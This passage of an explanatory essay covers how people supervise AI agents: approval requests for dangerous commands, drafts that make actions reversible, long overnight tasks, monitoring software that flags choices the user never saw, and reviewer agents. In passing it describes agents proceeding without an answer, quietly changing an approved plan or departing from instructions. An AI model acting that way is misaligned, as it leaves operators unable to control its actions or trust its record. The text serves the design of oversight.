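Making requests rarer may not be enough, since testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Requests also have to make the consequences clear, for example by stating that a command will delete the only copy of a database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes that previewing an action's effects would improve decisions, but leaves testing this to future studies.

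Designers can also make fewer actions irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. An agent could, for example, write an email without sending it. For ordinary work, developers seem to want occasional contact. Of 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

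### When the work takes hours, or there are many agents

An operator who has to approve every action cannot start a large task and leave. If the agent needs an answer while the operator is asleep, it either waits or goes ahead without one. Drafts help here too, because the agent can prepare an irreversible action for approval and continue with other work.

A person who returns after several hours also uses the agent's running commentary to learn what it has already done. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do other things while the agent worked, but found the long record hard to follow when they came back. By then, the agent may also have changed the plan they approved.

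*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important choices that the user never saw, such as an assumption the agent made because the request was incomplete, or a departure from the user's instructions. The software must also point to the evidence for each choice, so that the user can check it without reading the whole record.

Even rare approval requests add up when several agents work at once. If agents ask for approval on 0.8% of their actions, one agent taking 1,000 actions overnight would ask about eight times, and ten such agents would ask about 80 times. To judge each request, the operator would also have to remember what that agent was doing.

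Developers have begun to hand some of this supervision to other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers most often delegated the review of finished work, but they kept some of the review themselves because people and agents catch different errors. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks its work himself.

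A reviewing agent built on the same model may misread a request in the same way as the agent it is checking. If it sees only the first agent's plan, it can't tell if the plan left something out. It should also receive the user's original request and check the result directly, for example by opening the shopping cart and counting the items.
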